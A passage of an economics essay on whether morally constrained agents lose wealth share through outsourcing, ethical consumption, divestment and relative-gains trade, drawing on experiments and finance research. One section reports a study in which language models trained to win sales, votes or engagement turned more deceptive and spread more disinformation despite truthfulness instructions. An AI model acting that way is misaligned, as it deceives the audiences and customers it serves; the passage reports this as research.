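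An intermediary who makes no decisions can still make people behave worse. Drugov, Hamman and Serra (2014), in *Intermediaries in Corruption*, put participants in groups of four: a citizen, a public official, an intermediary and a bystander. Each participant started with 35 units of experimental money, worth 25 cents per unit. The citizen could offer a bribe, and the official decided in advance which amounts to accept. Apart from the bribe, a corrupt deal brought the citizen 16 units, cost the official 5 and cost the bystander 15. The citizen had to send the bribe through the intermediary, who kept a commission of 1 unit and had to pass on the rest.

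Corruption was more common in these groups than in groups where citizens bribed officials directly, even though citizens got nothing tangible for the commission. According to Agencia SINC's *Intermediaries Increase Corruption*, Drugov had not expected such a passive intermediary to have any influence. In a questionnaire after the game, citizens who had acted corruptly were more likely to consider their decision fair if they had gone through an intermediary. Bystanders also judged these citizens less harshly.

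A completed bribe made the citizen, the official and the intermediary better off by 11 units in total, of which the intermediary got only 1. By the rule for a single trade, a group that keeps ten elevenths of the surplus loses share only if it already holds more than 91 percent of all wealth. But the bystander lost 15 units, more than the other three gained together.

The rule ignores such losses because the minds erased in the opening example owned nothing. If the act also destroys an amount h of wealth belonging to other constrained agents, a purchase raises the constrained share only if

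b > x + (1 − x)h / S

Suppose constrained agents hold half of all wealth, the surplus S is 6, and constrained bystanders lose 1. The constrained agents' share of wealth then rises only if the buyers keep more than 58 percent of the surplus, compared with 50 percent if the bystanders lost nothing. If everyone in the bribery experiment except the intermediary belonged to one group, that group would gain 10 units and lose 15 while the intermediary gained 1, so the group's share would fall whatever it had been before.

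Delegation doesn't always leave the recipient with less. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let principals choose whether to delegate. Principals who kept the decision gave recipients less than the agents did. Perhaps the people most comfortable keeping the money saw no need for an agent. Similarly, in the opening case, the unconstrained agents erase minds themselves, and only the constrained majority has a reason to hire anyone.

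Unscrupulous agents can also get the work even if no buyer looks for them. Schneider and colleagues found that people who are more willing to act immorally are less bothered by working in disreputable firms and industries. If everyone else avoids these jobs, an employer who ignores character will still hire mostly from this group.

Buyers may even do better with a more scrupulous agent. In an experiment in *Delegated Social Responsibility* (2026), principals paid agents a flat wage under unenforceable contracts. The agents chose how hard to work and how much to give to a third party or take from it. On average they took from the third party, and the more prosocial agents gave no more than the others. But the more prosocial agents produced higher total returns.

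An agent that will wrong third parties may also cheat the buyer. Suppose forbidden work is worth 10 and a permitted version is worth 8, and both sell for 6. If the supplier of the forbidden work fails to deliver one order in four, that work is worth only 7.50 on average, and the permitted version is the better purchase. This helps constrained agents only if agents that wrong third parties also tend to cheat buyers, because a supplier that erases minds but honours every contract would still win the order.

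### Choosing between harmless and harmful products

A principal who hires an agent leaves the final decision to the agent. In other experiments, buyers see exactly how much harm each product does and choose a seller accordingly.

In *Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?*, Bartling, Valero and Weber set up markets with six firms, six consumers and six bystanders. Each firm offered one type of product at a price it chose. Every product was worth 70 points to a consumer. The most harmful type cost 20 points to make and took 60 points from the bystanders in total, while the harmless type cost 30. Firms could also choose types in between, with each extra point of production cost reducing the bystanders' total loss by 6 points. Any firm could serve all six consumers, so competition was intense.

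If competition pushed prices down to cost, a consumer who bought the harmless product would gain 40 points per period instead of 50. This consumer follows a stricter rule than the constrained agents in the opening case, because it also refuses to pay for harm that others do.

Some people do pay this price. Bartling, Weber and Yao ran an earlier experiment in a similar market with only two types of product. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman report in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* that the fair and unfair products coexisted in that experiment, so the unfair one didn't necessarily drive out the fair one. The market may still have weakened people's scruples a little. Swiss participants made the fair choice 14 percentage points more often when deciding individually than as consumers in the market, though this difference was not statistically significant in every analysis. The difference was slightly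 larger among Chinese participants.

Coexistence means that buyers do not send all their money to the least scrupulous seller. Firms that make the fair product can grow as long as some buyers pay for it.

Bartling, Valero and Weber also tested whether richer consumers are more responsible. After ten periods, they raised some consumers' incomes and observed another 20 periods. The richer consumers bought products that did less harm, but the effect was very small unless the income increase was large, about as large as the growth in China's income per head between 2006 and 2017. How much other consumers had gained and how unequal incomes had become made no difference to what a consumer bought.

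This is encouraging for constrained agents, because outsourcing makes them richer even as their share of wealth falls, and they may then become more willing to pay for permitted substitutes. However, a smaller experiment by Friedrichsen, which Bartling and colleagues discuss, found the opposite. Consumers could buy from a firm that charged more and paid its worker more. Poor consumers did so in 17.7 percent of their choices and rich consumers in 10.2 percent. With only 18 poor and 19 rich consumers, this difference could easily be chance. The workers also earned slightly more than the firms on average, so a consumer who cared about equality might have preferred the firm that paid less.

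In Bartling and colleagues' experiment, firms took advantage of the richer consumers by charging higher markups on the less harmful products. Consumers paid more, but the more scrupulous sellers were rewarded. Suppose a harmful product costs 20 to make and sells for 22, while a harmless one costs 30 to make and sells for 36. The maker then earns a profit of 6 on each harmless product, compared with 2 on each harmful one. If the maker of the harmless product is a constrained agent, the whole markup stays within the constrained group.

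Schneider and colleagues found a premium for immoral work. Despite the apparent contradiction, both premiums can exist at once, because one compensates workers for doing harm and the other comes from customers who want to avoid it. A firm that has to pay its workers extra for dishonest work doesn't necessarily make more profit, so some of the money may go to workers who have no business to expand.

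Scruples probably affect the volume of trade more than the price. In *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019) compared markets where trading harmed third parties with markets where it did not. People traded less when trading caused harm, but prices depended mostly on market structure. A supplier's markup may therefore depend on how many competitors it has, as in the bargaining models, even if many of its customers have scruples.

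### When someone else will do it anyway

Tony Blair argued in 2002 that if Britain stopped its defence industry from selling weapons, someone else would supply them. Ziegler and colleagues call this argument the replacement logic. Buyers use it too. Ziegler and colleagues point out that it hardly applies in most laboratory markets, because each person can trade only one unit, so at least one side of every deal could prevent a trade by refusing.

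They therefore compared three types of market, with 100 participants in each type. Every market had five buyers and five sellers, and each unit traded cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, which would have bought measles vaccine for two people. The first units gave the buyer and seller €3.80 to share. This gain fell in steps to €0.20 for the last units, while the harm stayed the same. The table compares how much people traded with how much they would have traded if they had ignored the harm.

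| Limit on each trader | Amount traded, relative to purely selfish trading | Participants who tried to trade the least profitable units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 units | 78.3% | 32% |
| 15 units (the whole market) | 99% | 83% |

People who could each trade three units behaved much like people limited to one. Trade became almost completely selfish only when any trader could replace any other.

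The extra trades earned the participants little. Under Ziegler and colleagues' schedule, trading all 15 units gave the participants €22.20 and took €22.50 from UNICEF. The last nine units accounted for €13.50 of that loss but only €3.60 of the gains.

Participants traded these units even though they had not come to approve of doing so. When the researchers asked how socially appropriate it was to cancel a donation for money, the average answer was no better than "somewhat socially inappropriate" in all three types of market. People in the unrestricted market gave about the same answers as the others but acted against them more often.

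People were much more likely to try to trade the thirteenth unit when they expected others to try. In two further versions, the researchers told participants about an earlier session before they decided whether to trade that unit. Some heard about a session in which most people had tried, and expected about seven of the other nine traders to try. Others heard about a session in which nobody had tried, and expected between three and four. Among participants who had to move first, 70 percent of those told that most had tried attempted the trade, compared with 44 percent of those told that nobody had.

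A boycott might therefore sustain itself if its members can see one another abstaining. Knowing that the others have similar values doesn't seem to be enough. Ziegler and colleagues grouped people with average moral concern and told them they were grouped this way, and they still traded 99.8 percent of the units. In an experiment by Bartling and Özdemir, people did not use the replacement excuse if there was a social norm that the selfish action was immoral. But participants in the unrestricted market had such a norm and broke it, so constrained agents could not rely on one to sustain a boycott.

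The selfish trading could also have come from what Ziegler and colleagues call market selection, which is closer to the worry about outsourcing. If trade is unlimited, a few people who don't care about the harm can do most of the trading, so the least scrupulous determine the total. Air travel has a similar imbalance, with 12 percent of American adults taking 68 percent of the trips. But Ziegler and colleagues found that market selection contributed little in their experiment. Among participants with below-average moral concern, 94 percent tried to trade the least profitable units, but so did 72 percent of those with above-average concern. Groups that combined people from both extremes traded 100 percent of the units, hardly more than the groups of similar people.

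Selection could make little difference because almost everybody joined in. Very few participants would have counted as constrained agents. In a private task before the main experiment, participants could cancel donations in exchange for sums of up to twice the donation's value. Only 32 of 981 refused every offer, and some of them might have accepted a larger one. People who had refused more than the donation's value in private were about as willing as others to trade in an unrestricted market.

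Agents with an unbreakable rule would have stayed out, and their competitors would have gained. Suppose the five sellers in a market of 15 units receive half of all gains, an average of €2.22 each. If one seller refuses to trade in the unrestricted market, the other four can still sell all 15 units, and their average profit rises by 25 percent. If one seller refuses in the market with a limit of three units each, the others can sell only 12. This saves enough vaccine for six people, but the three lost units are the least profitable, so the other sellers' average profit still rises by 22 percent.

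A seller who wants to reduce harm therefore has a good reason to refuse in the restricted market but not in the unrestricted one. Refusing makes the seller's competitors richer in both markets. The human participants mostly avoided this disadvantage by giving up their scruples, which would have been conversion rather than selection.

### Whether trading changes the traders

An influential experiment by Falk and Szech suggested that markets themselves weaken moral restraint. Of the people who decided alone, 45.9 percent were willing to kill a mouse for €10, compared with 75.9 percent in a market where each person could trade once.

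The comparison was not quite fair, because people deciding alone chose only once, while those in the market had repeated opportunities. When Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated both tasks, the difference disappeared, but it remained when Ziegler and colleagues did the same. Ziegler's team counted the participants who cancelled a €1.50 donation in exchange for €1.50 or less. In the first period, 49 percent of people deciding alone did so, compared with 62 percent in a market with a limit of one unit. By the end of the fourth period, 59 percent of those deciding alone had done so at least once, compared with 89 percent in the market.

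Repetition matters to a constrained agent because one lapse is enough to end a strict rule. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of giving in each time it gets an offer, it has a 63 percent chance of giving in at least once over 100 offers. Outsourcing might help because the agent would no longer have to consider these offers. But a buyer who deals with suppliers every day is constantly reminded of how much money those suppliers make.

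A much larger project found only a small effect of competition. As one of the teams explained in The Conversation, 45 teams from around the world each designed their own experiment on whether competition makes people less moral. The project registered all 45 experiments in advance so that nobody could leave out unwelcome results. On average, competition worsened the behaviour of the 18,123 participants by 0.1 standard deviations. If moral behaviour followed a bell curve, the typical person who had competed would behave worse than about 54 percent of those who had not, instead of 50 percent. The results varied widely between experiments, and in some, competition improved behaviour.

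In that team's own experiment, pairs of people competed in a number-guessing game and then each played a separate game that tested their honesty. The winners were as honest as before, but the losers became 0.34 standard deviations more dishonest. The team found this pattern by exploring its data afterwards and had not yet replicated it.

If the pattern is real, constrained agents who see a falling share of wealth as losing might begin to drop their constraint as the suppliers catch up with them, even though their own wealth is still growing. Bartling and colleagues' finding that only absolute income matters suggests they would not. But paying extra to spare a bystander is different from staying honest after a defeat, and the participants in both experiments had only a short time to get used to falling behind.

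Even slow conversion would reduce the constrained share considerably over decades. If agents holding 1 percent of the constrained group's wealth give up their constraint each year, the group's share falls exactly as fast as it would with a markup of 1 percent. With both, it would fall from 90 percent to 50 percent in about 29 years, instead of 59 with only one of them. The experiments can't establish the rate of conversion, because a change in behaviour during a session of an hour or two might be temporary or the first of many.

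### AI agents that compete for customers

Training an AI agent to win customers can change how it behaves. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) optimised language models for success in simulated markets, elections and social media. The models became better at winning but behaved worse.

| Setting | Improvement in results | Accompanying change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
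| Election campaigns | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when El and Zou told the models to be truthful. Training that rewards an agent for winning may therefore lead it to break a rule that exists only in its instructions. This is conversion, but it can have the same result as selection if developers keep only the versions that sell best.

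The audiences in these simulations rewarded deception without needing to want it. They responded to the messages that appealed to them, and more of those messages turned out to be deceptive. Constrained agents who outsource differ in that they know what they are paying for, but they could still be deceived about permitted substitutes. A supplier competing for customers with scruples might secretly erase minds and sell the work as harmless. Buyers would then pay the higher price and still enrich the unconstrained. The consumers in Bartling and colleagues' markets could reward harmless products only because the experimenters guaranteed that the information about harm was true.

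None of the experiments on delegation or harmful products lets a supplier's profits compound. Participants in the bribery experiment played only once. The firms in Bartling and colleagues' markets received the same basic income every period, and each could already serve every customer, so they had no use for extra capital. Ziegler and colleagues' markets ran for four periods with the same ten traders. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market of AI agents had growth but no trade between the agents.

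Researchers could combine the two cheaply by using AI agents. They could give constrained agents 80 percent of the money in a simulated economy, forbid them to perform one profitable task, and let them buy the results from other agents in half of the runs. All agents would reinvest their earnings in more work. If the task earned 6 percent per round after costs and suppliers charged a markup of 3 percent, then according to the growth equations, the constrained agents would hold about 44 percent of all wealth after 20 rounds with trade and 55 percent without it. A smaller gap would suggest that the buyers had bargained the markup down or found a substitute, and researchers could tell which from the record of prices and purchases.

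## Investors who refuse to own certain firms

In stock markets, unlike in these experiments, profits compound for decades. These markets also show what can happen when agents abstain, because some investors refuse to own firms whose business they object to, such as tobacco companies. Selling shares for this reason is called divestment.

Refusing to own a firm can enrich the people who do own it. Suppose a share pays 5 a year and sells for 100, a return of 5 percent. If many investors won't hold it, the price falls until others are willing to hold more, perhaps to 80. Anyone who buys at 80 still receives 5 a year, a return of 6.25 percent. If the sellers have moral constraints and the buyers don't, wealth moves towards the unconstrained buyers even though nobody has bought any goods or services from them.

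### Why ethical investors accept lower returns

Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2019), in *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium*, give each firm a score g, which is positive if its activities benefit outsiders ("green") and negative if they do harm ("brown"). Investors care about money and risk, but some also enjoy owning green firms and dislike owning brown ones. When every share has an owner, the expected return on a share, above the return on a riskless asset, is

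β × (market premium) − (d / a) × g

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the whole market, and the market premium is the extra return on shares in general. d is the average strength of investors' ethical tastes, weighted by wealth, and a is their aversion to risk. A brown firm therefore returns more than its risk alone would justify, and a green firm returns less. The difference shrinks if investors are more averse to risk, because they are less willing to hold a lopsided portfolio.

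Investors with stronger ethical tastes earn less, but by their own standards the satisfaction of owning green firms makes up for it. Investors with no such tastes do best by holding a higher proportion of brown shares than the market as a whole.

If everyone's tastes are equally strong, everyone holds the whole market, because somebody has to own each firm and prices adjust until people are willing to own it. Agents that refuse to own a firm at any price would behave differently, so the model fits reluctant investors better than those with a strict rule.

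In this model, caring about the total harm that firms do doesn't change how anyone invests, because each investor is too small to affect the total. Prices move only if investors dislike owning harmful firms. An agent would therefore sell its shares if it objected to profiting from erasure, but not if it only wanted fewer erasures.

### Fifty years of lower returns

Suppose constrained agents hold 90 percent of all wealth, everyone reinvests everything, and the constrained earn 1 percentage point a year less than the unconstrained. After 50 years, the constrained share falls to about 85 percent. If the two groups start with equal wealth, the constrained share falls from 50 percent to 38 percent over the same period.

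In Pastor and colleagues' model, the gap depends on how much wealth the ethical investors hold. Let Δ be the yearly return an ethical investor would give up for certain to hold its preferred portfolio instead of the whole market, if nobody else shared its tastes. If ethical investors hold a fraction x of all wealth, they earn 2xΔ less than the others and 2x(1 − x)Δ less than the market. If the same thing happens every year, their share changes by

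−2x²(1 − x)Δ

Pastor and colleagues consider values of Δ from 1 to 4 percent. The table shows the ethical investors' share after 50 years if actual returns match expected ones.

| Share at the start | Δ = 1% | Δ = 2% | Δ = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 65% | 40% |
| 50% | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| 10% | 9% | 8% | 7% |

A small group loses little because it hardly affects prices, so the shares it avoids are not much cheaper for anyone else. A large majority loses much more. With 90 percent of all wealth and a Δ of 1 percent, it earns 1.8 percentage points less per year than the minority. Outsourcing is also most dangerous to a large majority's share, so it can't protect its position just by investing ethically instead.

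Actual returns can differ from expected ones for a long time. If ethical tastes unexpectedly become stronger or more common, demand for green shares raises their price, which benefits existing owners. Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues cite later work by Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor, which found that green stocks outperformed brown ones by a cumulative 174 percent from 2012 to 2020 because money flowed into green strategies. But such price rises eventually stop, while the lower expected return continues. If green shares gain 20 percent on brown ones and then return 1 percentage point less each year, they lose that gain in about 18 years.

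No study found so far compares the total wealth of ethical investors with everyone else's over several decades. *When Green Investors Are Green Consumers* (Sauzet and Zerbib, 2022) comes closest in theory, with a model in which the green investor's share of wealth changes over time, but its data measure the shares that green funds hold. These holdings grow both when new customers join (conversion) and when investments do well (selection), so a group could earn less than everyone else for decades and still appear to be growing because it kept recruiting.

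### The premium on sin stocks

The best-known evidence that shunned firms earn higher returns comes from "sin stocks", the shares of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared American sin stocks with similar shares from 1965 to 2006. The sin stocks returned 0.26 to 0.29 percentage points more a month, or a little over 3 points a year, after adjustments for characteristics such as firm size. Without tobacco, the difference was about 2.5 points a year. Sin stocks also sold for 15 to 20 percent less than other shares, relative to measures such as book value.

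Institutions held about 23 percent of the average sin stock, compared with 28 percent of similar stocks. The shortfall came from investors exposed to public criticism, such as pension funds and universities. Mutual funds and independent advisers, a category that includes hedge funds, did not avoid sin stocks. Hong and Kacperczyk think these less constrained investors don't have enough money, or enough appetite for risk, to eliminate the discount on sin stocks. Some of the extra return may also compensate owners for the risk of lawsuits.

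Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, instead attribute the premium to sin companies being very profitable and expanding cautiously. They studied alcohol, tobacco, gambling and weapons companies in several markets and at first found a similar premium in America and Europe. It disappeared once they took into account that shares in firms with these traits tend to do well in any industry.

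If this is right, shunning doesn't explain why sin stocks are profitable to own. Investors who avoid them still lose some return, but Blitz and Fabozzi point out that they can make up the loss by buying more shares in permitted firms with the same traits. Those shares would be a permitted substitute for sin stocks.

Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021), in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, disagree. Using Hong and Kacperczyk's definition of sin stocks and data from 1963 to 2018, they found a premium of 0.43 percentage points a month after adjusting for seven factors. The premium grew after 2009, when Hong and Kacperczyk's paper appeared. Investors usually compete away much of a premium once researchers publish it, but a fund whose rules forbid tobacco shares can't buy them even if it learns they are cheap. The choice and weighting of firms may explain part of the disagreement. Blitz and Fabozzi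 included weapons and gave large firms more weight, whereas Hong and Kacperczyk's best-known result weights all firms equally.

Even a large premium on sin stocks would have little effect on the constrained share of wealth, because the industry is small. The sin stocks in Blitz and Fabozzi's longest American sample averaged 2.5 percent of the market. If sin firms make up 2.5 percent of all wealth, return 2.5 points a year more than other firms, and belong entirely to unconstrained agents, the extra return comes to about 0.06 percent of all wealth each year. This would have the same effect as a markup of 0.06 percent in the earlier growth model, which reduces the constrained share from 90 percent to about 87 percent in 50 years. To match a markup of 1 percent, an industry with a tenth of all wealth would need a premium of 10 points a year.

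### Whether divestment starves firms of capital

People who divest usually hope to make it harder for a firm to expand. A firm's cost of capital is the return it must offer investors, so it has reason to fund only projects that earn more than that. If its share price falls, its cost of capital rises and some projects stop being worthwhile. Economists measure the rise in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

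Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate that divestment has raised the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points. Their formula depends on how much money is invested ethically, how many firms ethical investors avoid, and how closely the returns of avoided and permitted firms move together. They put ethical investment at less than 2 percent of American stock market wealth and the avoided firms at about a quarter of all firms. Because large portfolios of the two kinds of firm are good substitutes, other investors will swap one for the other for a tiny discount. They also found that entering or leaving a prominent ethical index had little effect on a firm's share price.

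*The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) objects that many other investors won't make this swap. Passive funds hold every firm in an index in proportion to its market value, so they don't buy extra shares when ethical investors sell. The remaining active investors have to buy those shares, and they want a larger discount for taking on so much of one kind of risk. In the paper's model, green investors gradually exclude the 10 percent of firms that pollute most.

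The table compares the estimates and shows what each would cost a firm that raises $1 million. The 8-basis-point figure comes from an interview with Berk in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* and uses a trade group's much higher count of the money in ethical investments.

| Estimate | Rise in the cost of capital, in basis points | Extra cost per year |
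|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen, main estimate | 0.44 | $44 |
| Berk and van Binsbergen, trade group's count | 8 | $800 |
| Cheng and colleagues: 5% of investors green, half of the rest active | 1–2 | $100–200 |
| 15% green, a tenth of the rest active | 18–24 | $1,800–2,400 |
| 30% green, a tenth of the rest active | 41–49 | $4,100–4,900 |
| 15% green, a tenth of the rest active, large climate risk | 93–136 | $9,300–13,600 |

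The last row is high because new climate policies could hurt all the polluting firms at once, which makes a portfolio full of them riskier. Excluding a firm also lowers its share price, by about 3 to 6 percent in the case with 15 percent green investors and no climate risk. Unconstrained agents who already owned the shares lose when the price falls, and the higher returns go to whoever holds the shares afterwards.

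In these models, it is hard to deprive a firm of capital without enriching its remaining owners, because the extra return the firm must offer investors is the extra return its owners expect. Divestment barely reduces the firm's capital or raises its owners' returns if Berk and van Binsbergen are right, but it has some of both effects if Cheng and colleagues are, and larger ones as ethical investors become more numerous.

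*Stochastic Social Preferences* (Dangl, Halling and colleagues, 2025) suggests a partial exception. In its model, brown firms can pay to adopt a green technology. When ethical tastes grow stronger, more firms switch, and the new supply of green shares keeps the difference in returns between green and brown shares small. Divestment could therefore change many firms without giving the owners of the remaining brown firms much of a premium. But this helps only if a firm has a permitted way to do its work at a reasonable cost.

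Constrained agents in the hypothetical economy are far more numerous than ethical investors now. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that ethical investors would need to hold over 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect, and call this unrealistic. But a constrained group with 90 percent of all wealth would be well above that threshold.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that all firms together are worth 100 and those that perform the forbidden act account for 20 of this. Constrained agents own 90 percent of every firm, so they have 18 units of forbidden shares to sell, while the unconstrained have only 8 units of permitted shares to offer in exchange. If the unconstrained can't borrow and both sides trade all of these shares, the constrained agents get 8 for shares that were worth 18. The unconstrained then own a fifth of the economy's firms instead of a tenth, and receive a fifth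 of the profits.

Forbidden firms would then have to raise all their money from unconstrained agents, so a new supplier might struggle to get started. An established supplier could still reinvest its profits. The constrained agents would have lost 10 percent of the economy's firms in a single sale, and they would keep paying the markup if they continued to buy the forbidden work.

### Owning a supplier and buying its product

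Buying a firm's product gives the firm revenue, but buying its existing shares gives money only to the previous owner. The firm receives money from investors only when it issues new shares or borrows. Someone who orders an hour of work from a short-lived copy therefore contributes more directly to the erasure of such copies than someone who buys an existing share in the firm that supplies them.

Unlike customers, owners can also vote. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that divestment gives these votes to people who probably care less about the harm. They recommend buying shares to influence management, or funding useful projects that wouldn't otherwise exist because they would lose money. Constrained agents could, for example, fund a permitted substitute that costs slightly too much to sell at a profit. They could also buy a majority of a supplier's shares, if its owners were willing to sell,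 and vote to end the act, though other suppliers might take over the orders.

An agent that buys the forbidden work but refuses to own any supplier pays a markup that goes entirely to the suppliers' owners, and it cannot recover part of that markup by investing early. Many people would find this refusal a natural limit, since the agent neither performs the act nor profits from selling it.

Agents that want to reduce the harm may do best to withdraw as customers and owners together. In *Responsible Investment and Responsible Consumption* (Hakenes and Schliephake, 2021), households that only sell their shares raise the return on the firm's remaining capital, which attracts other investors. If they only stop buying the product, its price falls and other customers buy more. The most efficient policy is to reduce investment and consumption in the same proportion, which leaves prices unchanged.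 For example, if a group that provides 30 percent of a firm's capital and buys 30 percent of its output withdrew both, the firm would shrink by 30 percent and its remaining owners would earn no more per unit invested than before.

However, people who prefer permitted products may have a financial reason to own the firms they avoid as customers. In Sauzet and Zerbib's model, brown firms do relatively well when green goods become scarce and expensive, so owning their shares insures green consumers against that risk. Sauzet and Zerbib estimate that this effect has reached 30 to 40 basis points a year in the American stock market, offsetting much of the return that investors lose by preferring green shares. Constrained agents that rely on a permitted substitute could likewise insure themselves by owning shares in the suppliers of forbidden work, whose profits would rise if the substitute became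 expensive. An agent whose rule forbids it to profit from the act could not insure itself this way.

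## Trade that enriches a rival state

Governments face a similar problem when they trade with a country they may one day fight. Both countries get richer, but the rival can spend its gain on weapons. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how often this worry prevents trade and how often it should.

### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain from a deal is how much richer the deal makes it. Its relative gain is how much more it gains than its partner. If a deal makes one state richer by 25 and its partner by 60, the first state's absolute gain is 25 and its relative gain is −35.

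Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that states often turn down such deals. No world government protects them, so each has to worry that today's partner will become tomorrow's enemy. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, discusses the formula Grieco proposed for a deal's value to a state. If V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and r is its sensitivity to the gap, the value is

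V − r(W − V)

If a state would gain 25 from a deal and its partner 60, a state with a sensitivity of 0.7 values the deal at 0.5 and just accepts it. At a sensitivity of 0.8, the value is −3 and the state refuses. Lieshout used the first case to show that the formula is milder than Grieco's general claim that a state will avoid a deal if its partner gains more.

Lieshout also objected that Grieco had ignored what happens after a refusal. A state that would otherwise be destroyed by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Constrained agents should likewise compare the results of trading with the results of refusing. If their share of wealth would fall even under a boycott, a fall under trade is not enough reason to stop buying.

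In the opening example, the buyers' share of wealth fell even though they gained 4 and the suppliers gained only 2. Grieco's formula gives them no cause for concern because it compares the amounts gained, and that comparison can miss a loss of share when one side starts out wealthier.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained states' concern about a rival's gains by the constraints they face, without assuming that they dislike falling behind. If a rival could profitably use force, its gains may fund a later attack. If force is too costly to be a real option, the same states can concentrate on their absolute gains. Morally constrained agents with secure property would likewise have less reason to mind their suppliers' growth, although a richer supplier could still outbid them for land or other limited resources.

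A threatened state can also spend part of its own gain on defence. Morrow argued in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* (1997) that unequal gains should therefore rarely prevent trade, unless states spend a large fraction of them on their armed forces. In the opening example, if the suppliers spent their whole gain of 2 on weapons, the buyers could match them and still keep 2.

Matching the suppliers' spending on weapons is not enough if power depends on the ratio between the two sides' forces. Buyers who started with nine times the suppliers' forces would have to spend 18 to preserve that ratio, but they gained only 4. They could afford to preserve it only if the suppliers spent less than about 22 percent of their own gain on weapons.

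The larger country faces this difficulty in the model by Garfinkel and colleagues. The smaller country gains more from trade relative to its size and spends a greater share of its extra income on arms, while the larger one saves more for future consumption. A war would then give the smaller country a chance to seize those savings. As war becomes more likely, the larger country tends to refuse trade at smaller differences in size.

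### Why the number of states matters

The earlier rule for a single trade can illustrate Snidal's finding that relative gains matter less when there are more states. Suppose every state starts with 10 units of wealth, and two of them make a trade that brings one state 1 unit and the other 2. The table shows the share of total wealth held by the state that gains less.

| Number of states | Share before the deal | Share after the deal |
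|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.7% |

A state that gets a third of the joint gain from a deal increases its share of all wealth if it held less than a third beforehand. It gains less than its partner but more than states outside the deal. Refusing might also achieve little, because the partner could make a similar deal with another state. Snidal still expected relative gains to influence which states cooperate with each other when a few states dominate.

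Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated these results in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the argument, and that Powell's model left out other reasons for states to care about gaps. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged two other assumptions, arguing that states compare percentage gains and that new states now usually arise when an existing one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. If both points hold, concern about relative gains can still inhibit cooperation as the number of states grows.

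In the opening example, the buyers' wealth grows by 4.4 percent and the suppliers' by 20 percent, whether one buyer owns all 90 units or ninety buyers own one each. Dividing the same wealth among more owners changes these percentages only if it also changes the price.

### Buyers who care about their group

Snidal's result holds for constrained agents if each cares only about its own position, as in the earlier example with 80 buyers. But if the buyers care about their combined share, they resemble one large state facing one rival, and having many buyers no longer removes the problem.

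A project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, raises a related objection. In Snidal's model, only two actors cooperate at a time. The project's researcher claimed to have shown in a master's dissertation that the conclusion fails when many states produce a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. The constrained share is a public good for the agents who care about it, because a buyer that abstains bears the whole loss while all those agents benefit.

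Most buyers would probably care about both their own share and their group's. Let q be one buyer's share of all wealth, and let w be the importance it gives to a percentage point of its group's share, relative to a point of its own. A small purchase changes the buyer's own share in proportion to b − q and the group's share in proportion to b − x. If b is less than x, the buyer should abstain when

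w > (b − q) / (x − b)

The next table applies this to a group that holds 80 percent of all wealth and splits the gains from trade evenly with its suppliers.

| Number of equal buyers | Each buyer's share of all wealth | Value of w above which a buyer abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.33 |
| 8 | 10% | 1.33 |
| 80 | 1% | 1.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.01% | 1.67 |

More buyers do make abstention less attractive, as Snidal's argument suggests. But the threshold levels off at 1.67, so an agent that cares twice as much about its group's share as about its own would abstain however many other buyers there were. (The calculation ignores any pleasure the buyer gets from simply being richer, which would raise the threshold.)

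Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, argued that when there are many powers and alliances can easily change, a state is unlikely to become safer by cutting back economic cooperation. Morally constrained agents have more reason than states to think in terms of fixed groups, because the moral difference between them and their suppliers may last much longer than an alliance. Liberman's argument therefore applies to them only if many agents adopt or drop the constraint.

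### What governments have done

Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield argued in 1993 that income from trade frees resources for arms. Trade therefore makes a country less secure if its partner is an enemy and more secure if its partner is an ally. Private traders have no reason to consider these effects, but governments do, so Gowa and Mansfield expected trade to be freer within alliances than between them. They tested this on data from an 80-year period beginning in 1905 and found that alliances had a large effect on trade between pairs of countries, especially when two blocs dominated the world.

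Later work by Morrow and others (1998) tested a similar hypothesis and found the effect of alliances on trade uncertain, according to *Trade Costs, Conflicts, and Defense Spending* (Seitz, Tarasov and Zakharenko, 2014). Allies may trade more for reasons unrelated to arms, such as similar political systems, so a correlation between alliances and trade doesn't prove that governments were trying to limit a rival's gains.

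Britain kept trading with Germany while preparing to fight it. As Garfinkel and colleagues recount, British colonies supplied food and raw materials for Germany's industrialisation, and London banks financed it. Germany supplied sheet metal to British shipbuilders, and optical equipment and khaki dye to the British army. Trade between the two countries nearly doubled between 1900 and the First World War. The British government believed that Britain gained substantially from freer trade with Germany, even if it didn't gain relative to Germany.

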